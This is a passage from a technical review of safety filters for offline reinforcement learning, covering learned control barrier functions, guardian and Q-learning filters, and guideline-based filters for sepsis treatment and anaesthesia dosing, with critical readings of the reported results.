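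On Frozen Lake, the shielded policies almost never had negative returns. With small datasets, however, they avoided the holes without reaching the goal. They therefore failed the requirement to reach the goal safely almost every time, even though they obeyed the shield at every step. The shield checks only that the goal is still reachable, so a robot can pass the check forever by staying in a safe place.

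In Wet Chicken, the specification requires the boat to reach the edge of the waterfall without going over, so the squares beside the waterfall are target states with a safety value of 1. The task continues after the boat reaches them, but the specification doesn't cover what happens next. The shield therefore treats the most dangerous squares in the river as safe to enter.

The baselines also made the comparison easier for the shield, since at least half of their behaviour was random and gave it many bad actions to remove. Experienced clinicians or ship captains make fewer obvious mistakes, and their records contain few samples of the actions they avoid. The intervals for those actions would stay wide, so the shield would tend to block them whether or not they were dangerous.

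## Barrier functions learned from offline data

The shield computed from a dataset is based on counts of how often each action led to each next state. Counting doesn't work for a robot whose position and speed vary continuously, because the same state almost never occurs twice. Control engineers often filter the actions of such systems with a control barrier function, which gives every state a safety score. Researchers now train neural networks on recorded data to produce these scores.

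### The decrease condition and the nearest allowed action

Barrier functions usually describe a system in continuous time:

$$\dot s=f(s)+G(s)\,a.$$

Here $\dot s$ is the rate at which the state changes, $f(s)$ is the part of the change that happens without any action, and $G(s)\,a$ is the effect of the action. A barrier function $B$ is valid if every unsafe state has a negative score and if, in every state with $B(s)\ge0$, some available action satisfies

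$$\nabla B(s)\cdot\big(f(s)+G(s)\,a\big)+\alpha B(s)\ \ge\ 0.$$

The first term is the rate at which the score changes under action $a$. The score can fall no faster than $\alpha$ times its current value. This limit shrinks to zero as the score does, so the score never becomes negative.

For the car approaching a wall, $B$ can be the spare stopping distance, $d-v^2/(2b)$. At 10 m/s, 12 m from the wall and with brakes that deliver 5 m/s², the car has 2 m to spare. Coasting would reduce $B$ at 10 m/s. With $\alpha=1$, $B$ may fall at no more than 2 m/s, so the car must brake at 4 m/s² or harder. With $\alpha=5$, coasting is just allowed. Full braking is always allowed.

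The filter then solves a small optimisation problem at each step:

$$\pi_{\text{safe}}(s)=\arg\min_{a}\ \|a-\pi(s)\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \nabla B(s)\cdot\big(f(s)+G(s)\,a\big)+\alpha B(s)\ge0.$$

The objective is quadratic in the action and the constraint is linear, so this is a quadratic program, which standard solvers can solve fast enough to use while the system is running. The solution is the allowed action closest to the policy's proposal. If the policy proposes coasting and $\alpha=1$, the car brakes at 4 m/s².

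### What a network fitted to data may lack

The policy $\pi$ appears in the quantity to minimise but not in the constraint. Therefore, if the barrier is valid and the dynamics are correct, a score that starts at or above zero never falls below it under any policy, as with a perfect filter. The standard theorem also requires that the filtered action doesn't change too abruptly with the state and that the condition holds at every instant, whereas a real controller may update only ten times a second.

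A barrier function is valid only if every state in the safe set has an action that satisfies the decrease condition. Algebraic methods can construct barriers that are guaranteed to be valid, but only for systems with a few variables, as Tabbara and Sibai explain in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism* (2025). A neural network can handle many more variables, but training checks its scores only at the states and actions in the data. Elsewhere, it may give a positive score to a state where no action satisfies the condition.

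This can happen even if the network fits its labels perfectly. A network trained only to distinguish crashes from other states would give a positive score to the fast car two metres from a wall. In that state, no amount of braking satisfies the condition, so the quadratic program has no solution.

### Conservative control barrier functions

Filtering also causes distribution shift, because a filter changes the policy's actions and so leads the system to states that may be missing from the filter's training data. Engineers who can collect new data may run the filter, label the new states and retrain until the training data matches the states the system visits. They can't do this with a fixed dataset, so Tabbara and Sibai train their barrier to steer away from unfamiliar states as well as unsafe ones.

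They start from recorded runs in which every state has a label, safe or unsafe. The training loss is a weighted sum of six terms:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{unsafe}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{ascent}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{descent}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{lip}}+\mathcal{L}_{c}.$$

- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}$ and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{unsafe}}$ push scores above zero in safe states and below zero in unsafe ones.
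- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ascent}}$ penalises recorded actions that led to a safe state but fail the decrease condition.
- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{descent}}$ penalises recorded actions that led to an unsafe state but pass it.
- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{lip}}$ penalises large jumps in score between consecutive states.
- $\mathcal{L}_{c}$ lowers the scores of unfamiliar states.

For the last term, the method samples random actions in each safe state and uses a learned dynamics model to predict where they lead. It then penalises a smoothed maximum of the scores in those predicted states $s'_v$:

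$$\mathcal{L}_c\ \propto\ \sum_{s\,\in\,\text{safe}}\tau\ln\sum_{v}\exp\big(B(s'_v)/\tau\big).$$

A smaller temperature $\tau$ brings this closer to penalising only the highest score. If a predicted state resembles safe states in the data, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}$ pushes its score back up. Nothing raises the scores of unfamiliar states, so those scores fall. The idea comes from conservative Q-learning, an offline method that lowers the estimated value of actions missing from the data.

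Tabbara and Sibai tested the barrier with several task policies on two navigation tasks and two simulated robots with speed limits. None of the tests used all six loss terms. The baselines included the same barrier without $\mathcal{L}_c$ and iDBF, an earlier method that labels the results of unfamiliar actions as unsafe. In the first navigation task, where the filter receives the robot's exact position, the barriers with and without $\mathcal{L}_c$ both prevented every collision. The table shows results for the other three tasks. For the second navigation task, where the filter receives only images, it gives the percentage of runs with a collision. For the robots, it gives normalised costs averaged over five policies, with a limit of 1.

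| Test | No filter | Barrier without $\mathcal{L}_c$ | Conservative barrier | iDBF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Images, controller that heads for the goal | | 20% | 4% | 80% |
| Images, policy that imitates all runs | 36% | 6% | 0% | 14% |
| Images, policy that imitates safe runs | 22% | 16% | 0% | 10% |
| Swimmer robot | 1.49 | 2.34 | 0.59 | 5.10 |
| Hopper robot | 0.74 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 2.23 |

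The conservative barrier did best in every row, but it didn't enforce a hard constraint. The robots' cost limit was 20 violations per episode, so a normalised cost of 0.59 means an average of about 12 violations. Even with the filter, one of the five policies exceeded the limit on both robots. Each percentage for the image task comes from 50 runs, and zero collisions in 50 runs is compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 6%.

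A learned filter can also make a system less safe. On Swimmer, the barrier without $\mathcal{L}_c$ raised the average cost by more than 50%, and iDBF more than tripled it. A wrong barrier can make the filter replace a harmless action with a dangerous one.

Small changes in training can also have large effects. Conservative Q-learning subtracts the score of the recorded next state from its penalty, so a network can also reduce the penalty by raising that score. The conservative barrier prevents this. When Tabbara and Sibai allowed it, the average collision rate on the image task rose from 1.3% to 46.7%. They state that their method offers no formal guarantee of safety or of avoiding unfamiliar states.

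### V-OCBF: a barrier trained without a dynamics model

The conservative barrier relies on labels for individual states, which may not identify states where a violation is already unavoidable. On the two robots, for instance, every state below the speed limit counted as safe. Tayal, Tayal and colleagues (2025), in *V-OCBF*, instead work backwards from violations. Their starting point is a margin $\ell(s)$ that is negative in unsafe states, such as the distance to an obstacle's edge. The ideal score is

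$$B(s_t)=\min\big\{\ell(s_t),\ \max_{a}B(s_{t+1})\big\}.$$

It scores each state by the worst moment still to come under the safest actions, as FISOR's feasibility value does, but with the opposite sign, so states where a violation is unavoidable have negative scores.

The maximum again raises the problem of untried actions, so V-OCBF uses only the next states in the records. Its training target for a recorded step from $s$ to $s'$ is

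$$Y=(1-\gamma)\,\ell(s)+\gamma\min\{\ell(s),\,B(s')\},$$

and its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\,\big|\tau-\mathbf{1}(Y<B(s))\big|\,\big(Y-B(s)\big)^2\Big].$$

In this formula, $\tau$ sets how much more an underestimate counts than an overestimate. At $\tau = 0.9$, an underestimate counts nine times as much, which pushes the score towards the best outcomes in the data.

Suppose half of the recorded drivers in some state braked in time, for a target of 1, and the other half crashed, for a target of −1. Averaging the targets gives the state a score of 0. With $\tau=0.9$ the score is 0.8, close to the correct value of 1, since braking was possible. Now suppose instead that every driver braked and half crashed because of ice. The targets are the same, and the loss doesn't depend on whether choice or chance produced them, so the score is again 0.8, but the correct value for a hard constraint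 is −1.

Tayal and colleagues found signs of this on three simulated robots. When they raised $\tau$ from 0.9 to 0.99, the average cost rose from zero on all three, reaching a high of 0.27 on Hopper.

Training the barrier does not require a dynamics model, but running the filter does, because the quadratic program contains $f$ and $G$. V-OCBF learns both from the same records. On a simulated vehicle that must steer around an obstacle, 0.5% of episodes had a violation with the true model, 1.7% with the learned model, and 3.7% with a learned model trained for only a quarter of the usual time.

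The table gives the percentage of episodes with a violation for the vehicle and for a boat that must avoid obstacles in a river. The current can be twice as fast as the boat, so a collision with an obstacle downstream may become unavoidable long before it happens. All the filters in the table were applied to a policy that imitates the recorded actions.

| Method | Vehicle | Boat |
| --- | --- | --- |
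| Imitation, no filter | 51.1 | |
| CPQ | | 45.9 |
| C2IQL | | 29.2 |
| FISOR | 4.2 | 14.2 |
| Imitation with a plain learned barrier | 7.5 | 11.6 |
| Imitation with a conservative barrier | 6.4 | |
| Imitation with V-OCBF | 1.7 | 2.4 |

V-OCBF also had the fewest violations on five simulated robots with speed limits. The vehicle result seems to come from $\tau=0.99$, though the paper gives 0.9 as its setting; with 0.9, the rate was 2.3%, still the lowest. The vehicle's training data were unusually favourable, because they came from random steering from 1,500 random starting states. Records from careful drivers would cover far fewer of the states near the obstacle.

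The formal result assumes that the barrier and its rate of change are exact, in which case a system in the safe set stays there at the next step. Tayal and colleagues say that approximation, limited data and model errors can all break this guarantee in practice, and they describe the learned barrier as "not a formally verified certificate". If no action satisfies the barrier condition, their filter relaxes it and adds a penalty for doing so, though they report that this was rarely necessary.

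The discount factor $\gamma$, which keeps training stable, adds another gap between the ideal and the trained barrier. If the margin is 1 in every state before an unavoidable failure and −0.1 at the failure, then with the paper's $\gamma=0.99$, the target $n$ steps before the failure is $1-1.1\times0.99^n$. This is positive for $n\geq10$, so even with unlimited data, the barrier would classify those states as safe although failure is unavoidable. Margins usually shrink on the way to a failure, which weakens the effect.

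### How the dependence moves from the policy to the filter

When a safety filter uses a learned barrier, the safety claim depends on the filter's training rather than the policy's. Specifically, it depends on how well the barrier was trained and on whether the states encountered at runtime resemble those in its training data.

The policy still matters because it helps determine which states the filter has to handle. In the image task, Tabbara and Sibai paired the same kind of barrier with three policies. The conservative barrier had no collisions with the two policies that imitated the data, but some with the controller that headed for the goal. They explain that an unverified barrier often fails the decrease condition for some state-action pairs, and that the task policy influences which pairs occur.

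A policy trained to maximise reward can encounter these errors far more often than one that acts at random. Suppose a warehouse robot must choose among 100 gaps between shelves, and the barrier classifies 99 of them correctly but approves one that is too narrow. A policy that chose gaps at random would choose the narrow one on 1% of trips. If the narrow gap is on the shortest route, a policy that minimises travel time will choose it on every trip, even though the barrier is still 99% accurate across the gaps.

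Offline training makes this more likely. Human operators would have avoided the narrow gap, so the barrier's score there is mostly extrapolation, and the policy may overrate the gap for the same reason. If the policy and the filter learn from the same records, the filter is least reliable in the places where the policy is most likely to need it.

### What the proof behind RLPD-GX covers

Some methods avoid this problem by specifying the filter's rules instead of training it. One example is RLPD-GX, an offline-to-online method, which starts from recorded data and then keeps learning by interacting with the environment. In *GUARDIAN*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) divide RLPD-GX into a learner that seeks reward and a guardian that enforces safety. Cai, Zhang and Wang (2026) claim provable safety in the title of a later version, *Provably Safe Offline-to-Online RL*.

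In the 2025 version, the guardian, which is not trained, receives a function $g(s,a)$ that equals 1 if an action is permissible and 0 otherwise. It replaces each proposed action with the nearest permissible one. The learner trains a policy and a set of critics, using only permissible actions when it estimates the value of the next state.

The theorem is about those value estimates. It concerns the update

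$$(\mathcal{T}Q)(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\max_{a':\,g(s',a')=1}Q(s',a')\Big],$$

and states that each application brings any two sets of estimates closer together by at least a factor of $\gamma$. Repeating the update therefore leads to a single set of values, those of the best policy that obeys $g$. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, bounded rewards, a discount factor below 1 and at least one permissible action in every state.

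The proof does not require $g$ to be correct. If $g$ permitted every action, including fatal ones, the update would be the ordinary one and the theorem would still hold. The theorem shows only that value learning converges under a given rule when updates are exact, which excludes the neural networks that RLPD-GX trains. Executed actions obey $g$ because the guardian replaces those that don't, but whether this keeps the system safe depends entirely on how $g$ was written.

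An experiment in the same paper supports the same conclusion. Cai and colleagues kept the guardian but removed its rule from the value updates, which the theorem covers. Learning became unstable and performance collapsed, but the time before the first violation stayed about the same. The guarded updates helped the policy learn, but the safety came from the rule given to the guardian.

In tests on the video game Seaquest, the median time to the first violation was 9,634 steps with the guardian and 4,156 with the best alternative. Because violations occurred with the guardian, either $g$ did not exclude everything that counted as a violation or the test also counted actions that were not executed, or both.

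### The Q-learning filter with perfect and imperfect training

In *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter*, Sue, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) prove a safety result for an entirely learned filter. Their method trains by interaction, not from a fixed dataset, but it shows clearly what a learned filter can guarantee.

They train a critic $Q$ on a reward designed for safety. Each step outside the unsafe region earns between 0 and 1, with more for being further away. Entering the unsafe region at step $t$ brings a penalty of

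$$\frac{1}{\gamma^{t}(1-\gamma)}.$$

The penalty grows with time to cancel the discounting. Discounted to the start of the episode, it always equals $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is more than the earlier rewards can add up to. With perfect training, recoverable states therefore have positive values, and states where failure is unavoidable have negative ones. The filter allows the proposed action $a$ if $Q(s,a)$ is above a threshold of zero, and otherwise takes the action with the highest value.

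They prove that if $Q$ is the exact optimal function and the system is in a recoverable state, the filtered action leads to another recoverable state. The theorem applies to any task policy but assumes predictable dynamics.

Sue and colleagues acknowledge that the filter loses its guarantee when training is imperfect. To compensate, they raise the threshold, which makes the filter more cautious. They report that this kept the system safe despite errors in the learned values, and they tested the filter in simulation and on a soft robotic limb.

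If every estimate is within $e$ of the true value, a threshold of $e$ ensures that each accepted proposal has a true value above zero. But when the filter rejects a proposal, it uses the same estimates to choose the fallback action, whose true value may be up to $2e$ below the best available. Near the edge of the recoverable region, that action can cause failure. In addition, $e$ is unknown for a trained network, and the errors may be largest for actions that are rare in the data.

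### Testing a filter apart from the policy

Defenders of learned filters can reply that depending on the filter is still better than depending on the policy, because a filter is reusable. Sue and colleagues designed theirs so that engineers can change the task policy without retraining the filter, and a barrier can be reused in the same way. Engineers could test one filter thoroughly and keep it each time they retrain the policy. They could also test it with policies designed to cause a violation, even if those policies do the task badly.

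This is an advantage, but ordinary test runs don't provide the evidence it needs. If a filter has no violations in 500 episodes, its true violation rate is probably below 0.6%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean episodes. Even then, the result would apply only to the policy used in the test, because a new policy may visit different states, as the goal-seeking controller did.

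To cover every policy, a test would have to show that the barrier function is valid. For every state with a score of at least zero, it would have to show that the state is not unsafe, that some available action satisfies the decrease condition, and that the dynamics model is accurate enough for the filter to identify such an action. It would also have to account for what happens between updates.

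A finite number of checks can be enough if the scores and dynamics change smoothly. Suppose the best available action satisfies the decrease condition with a margin of at least $m$ in every checked state. If that margin can't change by more than $L$ per unit of distance between states, the condition also holds in every state within $m/L$ of a checked one. Tabbara and Sibai cite earlier work that proves barriers correct in a similar way, assuming the data cover the whole region where the system will operate.

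The number of checks grows quickly with the number of variables. With ten values for each variable, the vehicle's three variables need 1,000 checks, while Hopper's eleven need 100 billion. Tayal and colleagues leave formal certification of their barrier to future work.

A fixed dataset also makes the barrier harder to check. Engineers can compare the barrier's scores with held-out records, but the decrease condition depends on how the real system responds to actions. The records contain little evidence of that response in states that operators avoided, and collecting more would require the experiments on patients or ships that offline learning is meant to avoid.

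## A guideline filter for sepsis treatment

A filter doesn't need to be learned from data if clinicians have already written rules that a program can check. Zhang and Mi (2026) built such a filter in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*. Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and it plays a part in about one in five deaths worldwide. Clinicians treat it partly with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels. Too little of either can leave the organs without enough blood, and too much can also do harm.

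Zhang and Mi derived four constraints from the 2021 guidelines of the Surviving Sepsis Campaign, which American and European intensive-care societies run together. They trained a policy to respect the constraints, then added a filter that checks each action against the guidelines before the system carries it out.

### Constrained training, then a filter

Zhang and Mi's training method, CPQ-IQL, combines constraint-penalised Q-learning (CPQ) with implicit Q-learning, an offline method that estimates the value of the best action from recorded actions alone. They describe a Lagrangian method with an adjustable penalty in place of CPQ's zero score for actions over the limit, so the policy may still break a rule when the estimated reward outweighs the penalty.

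They report these results over five random seeds:

| | CPQ-IQL alone | CPQ-IQL with the filter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Constraint violation rate | 22.88% (± 0.94) | 0.41% |
| Survival rate | 78.4% (± 1.8) | Not in the abstract |
| Decisions changed by the filter | | About 21% |

CPQ-IQL had the lowest violation rate of the training methods compared, but it still broke the rules often. The abstract describes the drop from 22.88% to 0.41% as a 97.2% reduction, but the correct figure is 98.2%.

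If the violation rate is per decision, the unfiltered policy would break a rule about 2.3 times per patient, since episodes in the simulator last about ten decisions. With the filter, there would be about one violation for every 24 patients.

The filter changed 21% of decisions, but the violation rate fell by 22.5 percentage points, slightly more than those changes would seem to explain. If Zhang and Mi count each broken rule separately, changing one decision may sometimes remove two violations. The filtered treatment may also lead patients to states where the policy's proposed treatments break fewer rules.

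In their abstract, Zhang and Mi don't name the four constraints or the competing methods, and they don't say which action the filter substitutes when it rejects a proposal. The choice of substitute could change patients' treatment considerably, as in the earlier example with four doses.

### The ICU-Sepsis simulator

All of these figures come from a simulator presented in *ICU-Sepsis*. Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas (2024) built it from the records of about 17,000 sepsis patients in MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care stays between 2001 and 2012. They wanted researchers to be able to test learning algorithms on a standard problem without applying for access to patient data.

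They divided each hospital stay into four-hour steps and described the patient at each step with 47 numbers, such as vital signs and laboratory values. A clustering algorithm grouped similar descriptions. The finished simulator has 716 states, three of which represent survival, death and the end of the episode. Each of the 25 actions combines one of five fluid doses with one of five vasopressor doses. Survival earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0, without discounting, so a policy's expected return is the probability that a patient survives.

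For each state and action, Choudhary and colleagues counted how often each next state followed in the records. They considered an action admissible in a state only if clinicians had taken it there more than 20 times. If $\mathcal{A}(s)$ is the set of admissible actions and $C$ counts events in the records, the transition probabilities are

$$p(s'\mid s,a)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{C(s,a,s')}{C(s,a)} & \text{if } a\in\mathcal{A}(s),\\[2ex] \dfrac{1}{|\mathcal{A}(s)|}\displaystyle\sum_{a'\in\mathcal{A}(s)}\frac{C(s,a',s')}{C(s,a')} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

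In the second line, if a policy selects an inadmissible action, the simulator carries out a randomly chosen admissible one instead. Choudhary and colleagues chose this rule because the records contain too little evidence to predict the effects of rare treatments. They also considered making inadmissible actions fatal, but that would have rewarded algorithms mainly for learning to avoid an invented danger.

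The simulator therefore has its own safety filter, which falls back on random replacement. An extreme dose that clinicians almost never gave can't hurt a simulated patient, because the patient never receives it.

The threshold of 20 also helps protect the simulator from treating chance successes as evidence that a rare action works. An earlier model that Choudhary and colleagues followed had used a threshold of 5. When they rebuilt the simulator with that setting, 96% of simulated patients survived under the best possible policy, compared with 77% of patients in the records. They suspect that such policies exploit rare actions that happened to precede good outcomes. This is the same overestimation problem that occurs in offline learning, but here it is part of the test environment.

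### Survival before and after filtering

The 78.4% survival rate looks less impressive compared with the benchmark's own figures. All the policies in the table except CPQ-IQL come from Choudhary and colleagues.

| Policy | Survival, threshold of 20 | Survival, threshold of 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random choice among all 25 actions | 78% | 74% |
| Clinicians' policy, estimated from the records | 78% | 77% |
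| Weakest of five online algorithms | 79% | 79% |
| Strongest of five online algorithms | 86% | 95% |
| Optimal policy | 88% | 96% |
| CPQ-IQL before filtering | 78.4% | |

CPQ-IQL does about as well as choosing doses at random. If the ± 1.8 is a standard deviation across the five runs, a 95% confidence interval for the average is about 76% to 81%, so the result is no evidence that the policy treats simulated patients better than random dosing does.

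Random dosing matches the clinicians because even a random choice in the simulator is among reasonable treatments. Choudhary and colleagues removed rare actions, and they explain that trained physicians made relatively few poor decisions.

CPQ-IQL's weaker performance has reasonable explanations. The online algorithms trained on 100,000 to 390,000 simulated patients before converging, while an offline method has only its dataset. The four constraints may also exclude some of the treatments that the optimal policy uses.

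In their abstract, Zhang and Mi report no survival rate after filtering. The filter changes 21% of decisions, or about two of the roughly ten made for each patient, so the earlier figure doesn't apply to the filtered system. Filters can reduce performance considerably when the policy wasn't trained with them, as Wu and colleagues found with their robots.

Random dosing gives 78% survival in this simulator, so survival after filtering may well be close to that. But a filter that always falls back on the same poor treatment could do worse than random dosing.

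The effect of the rules on survival is easy to compute, because Choudhary and colleagues published the simulator's complete transition table. Anyone who has coded the four constraints could remove the actions that break them and calculate the best survival rate still available. The difference between that rate and 88% would show how much obeying the rules reduces survival in the simulator. The same table could be used to calculate the exact survival rate of the filtered CPQ-IQL policy.

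### Why some violations remain

A filter may not eliminate violations, even if it checks every action against a rule, for several reasons.

**No compliant action.** Suppose a rule requires a vasopressor whenever mean arterial pressure, the average pressure over a heartbeat, is below 65 mmHg, the initial target recommended by the 2021 guidelines. If clinicians usually waited to see whether a pressure of about 63 mmHg would recover, every admissible action in that state may leave out the vasopressor. A filter that chooses only among admissible actions then could not satisfy the rule. Such states could explain a rate of 0.41% if they accounted for only 1 decision in 244.

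Two rules may each be easy to satisfy alone but impossible to satisfy together. One rule might require more fluid when blood pressure is low, while another forbids it after the patient has received a certain total. A patient with low pressure who has reached that total has no compliant treatment, even if every dose is otherwise admissible. Engineers then need to ask clinicians which rule takes priority, since more data would not settle it.

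**Constraints on outcomes.** A rule can apply to the patient's condition instead of the dose. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses such a rule, and its main safety measure is blood lactate, a sign of poor circulation. A filter can choose the dose but not the resulting lactate level. If the best available treatment brings the patient within the limit in 99% of cases, a filter that correctly chooses it will still violate the rule in the other 1%.

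The simulator's handling of rare actions could also produce violations. Suppose clinicians commonly used only three treatments in some state, and one of them breaks a rule. The policy proposes a forbidden dose, and the filter replaces it with a compliant dose that clinicians rarely gave. The simulator then picks one of the three common treatments at random, so the patient receives the one that breaks the rule a third of the time. This violation would appear in a count of simulated treatments but not in a count of requested actions. If the original proposal was equally rare, the filter also doesn't affect survival, because both requests lead to the same random choice.

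The abstract doesn't attribute the remaining violations to any of these causes, but it describes the filter as validating actions, which suggests that at least some of the constraints apply to doses. Outcome rules are unlikely to play a large part. Sepsis patients often have low blood pressure or high lactate whatever the treatment, so a rule about either would probably have left far more than 0.41%. The small remainder is consistent with missing compliant actions, conflicting rules, or a mismatch between the code that filters actions and the code that counts violations.

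A log of the remaining violations could distinguish between these explanations. If some states have no compliant action, the violations should occur in the same few states in all five runs, and a list of allowed actions for each state would show which rule is responsible. Violations caused by chance outcomes would follow actions that had passed the check. With 713 patient states and 25 actions, a program could check every combination in seconds.

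### Obeying the guidelines and protecting patients

In this study, a learned penalty left more than one violation for every five decisions, assuming the reported rate is per decision, while a check at decision time removed almost all violations. This also shows that the rules can nearly always be followed in this simulator.

The contribution of the constrained training is less clear because the abstract gives a filtered result only for CPQ-IQL. If the filter works for any policy, it should also bring an ordinary offline policy close to 0.41%. CPQ-IQL would then be worthwhile only if it needed fewer corrections or kept more patients alive after filtering. Testing this would require comparing the training methods with the filter added to each.

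Neither result shows that patients would be safer. The filter and the violation count use the same guidelines, so a lower count shows only that the filter enforces them. The simulator is poorly suited to testing whether enforcing them helps patients. Blocking dangerous overdoses should be one of the filter's main benefits, but the simulator never carries out doses that clinicians rarely gave. A filter could therefore block every overdose a policy proposes without saving any simulated patients.

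Clustering removes other differences between patients. A state with an average pressure of 66 mmHg may include patients at 58, and a filter that checks the average against a limit of 65 would treat the whole group as above it. The transition counts can also mix the effect of a drug with the reason for giving it. Clinicians tend to give higher doses to sicker patients, and if the 47 numbers don't fully capture how sick a patient is, the simulator will make the higher dose look worse than it is. Choudhary and colleagues warn against using ICU-Sepsis to draw conclusions about medical practice, and note that it leaves out important considerations such as the need to change vasopressor doses gradually.

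The rules also need medical evidence. SCCM's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign* page presents the 2021 edition as guidance for clinicians, who can depart from it when a patient's condition warrants it. A filter removes that discretion unless someone can override it. *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare* (2024) similarly objects that simple dose limits ignore how much of a drug an individual patient can tolerate. The same limit could allow a harmful dose for one patient and block a necessary one for another.

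Guidelines also change. According to CHEST Physician's *Updated sepsis guidelines balance rapid treatment initiation, antibiotic stewardship*, the latest edition extends the campaign's advice to care before the patient reaches hospital, and some of its recommendations are only conditional. Engineers would have to decide whether a conditional recommendation should block an action. They could easily update a filter's written rules, but would have to retrain a policy that had learned the old ones.

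Limits on the patient's condition are no easier to choose. *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* (2026) sets its safety limit for blood lactate at 8.5 mmol/L, but reports that levels above 4 mmol/L are associated with significantly higher mortality. A policy could keep every patient at 8 mmol/L without violating the limit. The paper acknowledges that the medical case for this limit needs more scrutiny.

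On a real ward, a filter would also have to work with incomplete measurements. Liang, Pan and Xiong (2026), in *Learning Dynamic Representations and Policies from Multimodal Clinical Time-Series with Informative Missingness*, point out that staff often record vital signs routinely but run laboratory tests only when someone orders them. They also found that sicker patients had more frequent measurements. If nobody has noticed that a patient is getting worse, the filter may check the proposed dose against a lactate value that is many hours old.

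## A dose-limiting layer for anaesthesia in burn patients

Software can enforce a limit on a drug pump's rate more easily than a treatment guideline, because it sets the rate itself and doesn't have to interpret the patient's condition. *Deep learning guided propofol ketamine dosing and inflammation trajectories in elderly burns* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts such limits on a policy for anaesthetising burn patients aged 65 or over. Propofol keeps these patients unconscious but can lower their blood pressure. Ketamine, another anaesthetic, can replace some of the propofol.

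They built the system from 614 episodes in two American intensive-care databases and set aside another 206 for external validation. One model forecasts signs of inflammation, such as the protein interleukin-6 (IL-6). The dosing policy receives a summary from that model, along with the patient's recent blood pressure and heart rate and the total propofol and ketamine given so far. Its reward is higher when mean arterial pressure is between 65 and 90 mmHg. The reward falls as predicted IL-6 and propofol use rise, and when ketamine exceeds 10 micrograms per kilogram per minute. They trained the policy with conservative Q-learning, which penalises unfamiliar actions.

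### Four limits and a projection

After the policy proposes a dose, a projection moves it inside four limits. All figures below are in micrograms per kilogram per minute.

| | Limit | What the policy can propose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Propofol rate | At most 100 | Current rate plus or minus 15 |
| Change in propofol per 5 minutes | At most 20 | At most 15 |
| Ketamine rate | At most 20 | 0 to 20 |
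| Change in ketamine per 5 minutes | At most 5 | Up to 20 |

If the policy makes one decision every five minutes, it can't break the second or third limit even without the projection. The projection then has to enforce only the propofol ceiling and the limit on ketamine changes. For limits this simple, finding the nearest allowed dose means clipping each number:

$$r_p'=\min\{100,\ r_p+\Delta\},\qquad r_k'=\min\{r_k+5,\ \max\{r_k-5,\ a_k\}\}.$$

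Here $r_p$ and $r_k$ are the current propofol and ketamine rates, $\Delta$ is the proposed change in propofol and $a_k$ is the proposed ketamine rate. If a patient is receiving propofol at 90 and ketamine at 4, and the policy proposes rates of 105 and 12, the layer limits them to 100 and 9.

This guarantee needs no model of the patient and holds for any policy. If both current rates are below their ceilings, leaving them unchanged satisfies all four limits, so an allowed action exists. The exception is when a rate starts above its ceiling. For example, if an anaesthetist has set propofol to 130, the limit on changes allows a reduction only to 110, which is still above the ceiling. Yuan and colleagues don't say which limit would take priority.

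None of the four limits sets a minimum propofol dose, so a dose too low to keep the patient unconscious would pass the projection. The reward also favours using less propofol and has no term for depth of anaesthesia.

### Deferring to the anaesthetist

The system also withholds its dose recommendation and leaves the decision to the clinician if its confidence score is below 2.5 out of 5. It calculates this score from the width of the forecasts' uncertainty intervals, the number of recent measurements and the disagreement among several critics. It also shows which data are missing, such as an IL-6 measurement from the past 12 hours, and suggests a test.

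The system abstained at 7.3% of decision steps. With a decision every five minutes, it would abstain about twice in a two-and-a-half-hour operation, though abstentions may cluster in patients with few laboratory results.

When the system abstains, the clinician decides, but whether it abstains at the right moments depends on training. Critics trained on the same records can agree on a wrong value. Yuan and colleagues don't report whether the withheld recommendations were worse than the ones the system gave. That comparison would be the most direct test of the abstention rule. They also don't say how they chose doses for the withheld steps when they simulated the system's results.

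### Which layer removed the violations

The main safety result is a violation rate of 0.0%, compared with 4.2% for the policy Yuan and colleagues call unconstrained offline learning. The table compares these two policies with one trained to imitate the recorded clinicians. The figures for blood pressure and drug use come from simulation.

| | Imitation of clinicians | Without the projection | Full system |
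| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Violations of the hard constraints | Not reported | 4.2% | 0.0% |
| "Unsafe actions" | 6.8% | 8.1% | 2.1% |
| Time with pressure below 65 mmHg | 18.4% | 13.8% | 14.2% |
| Time with pressure between 65 and 90 mmHg | 62.3% | 69.4% | 71.8% |
| Patients started on vasopressors | 27.0% | 19.4% | 18.4% |
| Average propofol per episode | 918 mg | 756 mg | 807 mg |

In their discussion, Yuan and colleagues credit conservative training with eliminating the violations, and say that the projection adds a formal guarantee for cases that training misses. But their methods section defines the unconstrained policy as conservative Q-learning without the projection, so both policies had conservative training. The unconstrained policy still had a violation rate of 4.2%, so on this evidence, the projection removed the violations.

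No experiment in the paper measures what conservative training contributes. That would take four systems, all with the same abstention rule:

| | No projection | Projection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary offline Q-learning | Not tested | Not tested, but zero by construction |
| Conservative Q-learning | 4.2% | 0.0% |

Violations in the right-hand column can only reveal software faults, so the useful comparison is in the left-hand column. If ordinary Q-learning broke the limits 20% of the time, conservative training would account for most of the reduction, but if the rate was about 4%, it would account for almost none. Researchers should also measure how often and by how much the projection changes each policy's doses.

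The existing comparison may not isolate the projection's effect either. Yuan and colleagues report an abstention rate only for the full system, so the policy without the projection may also have lacked the abstention rule.

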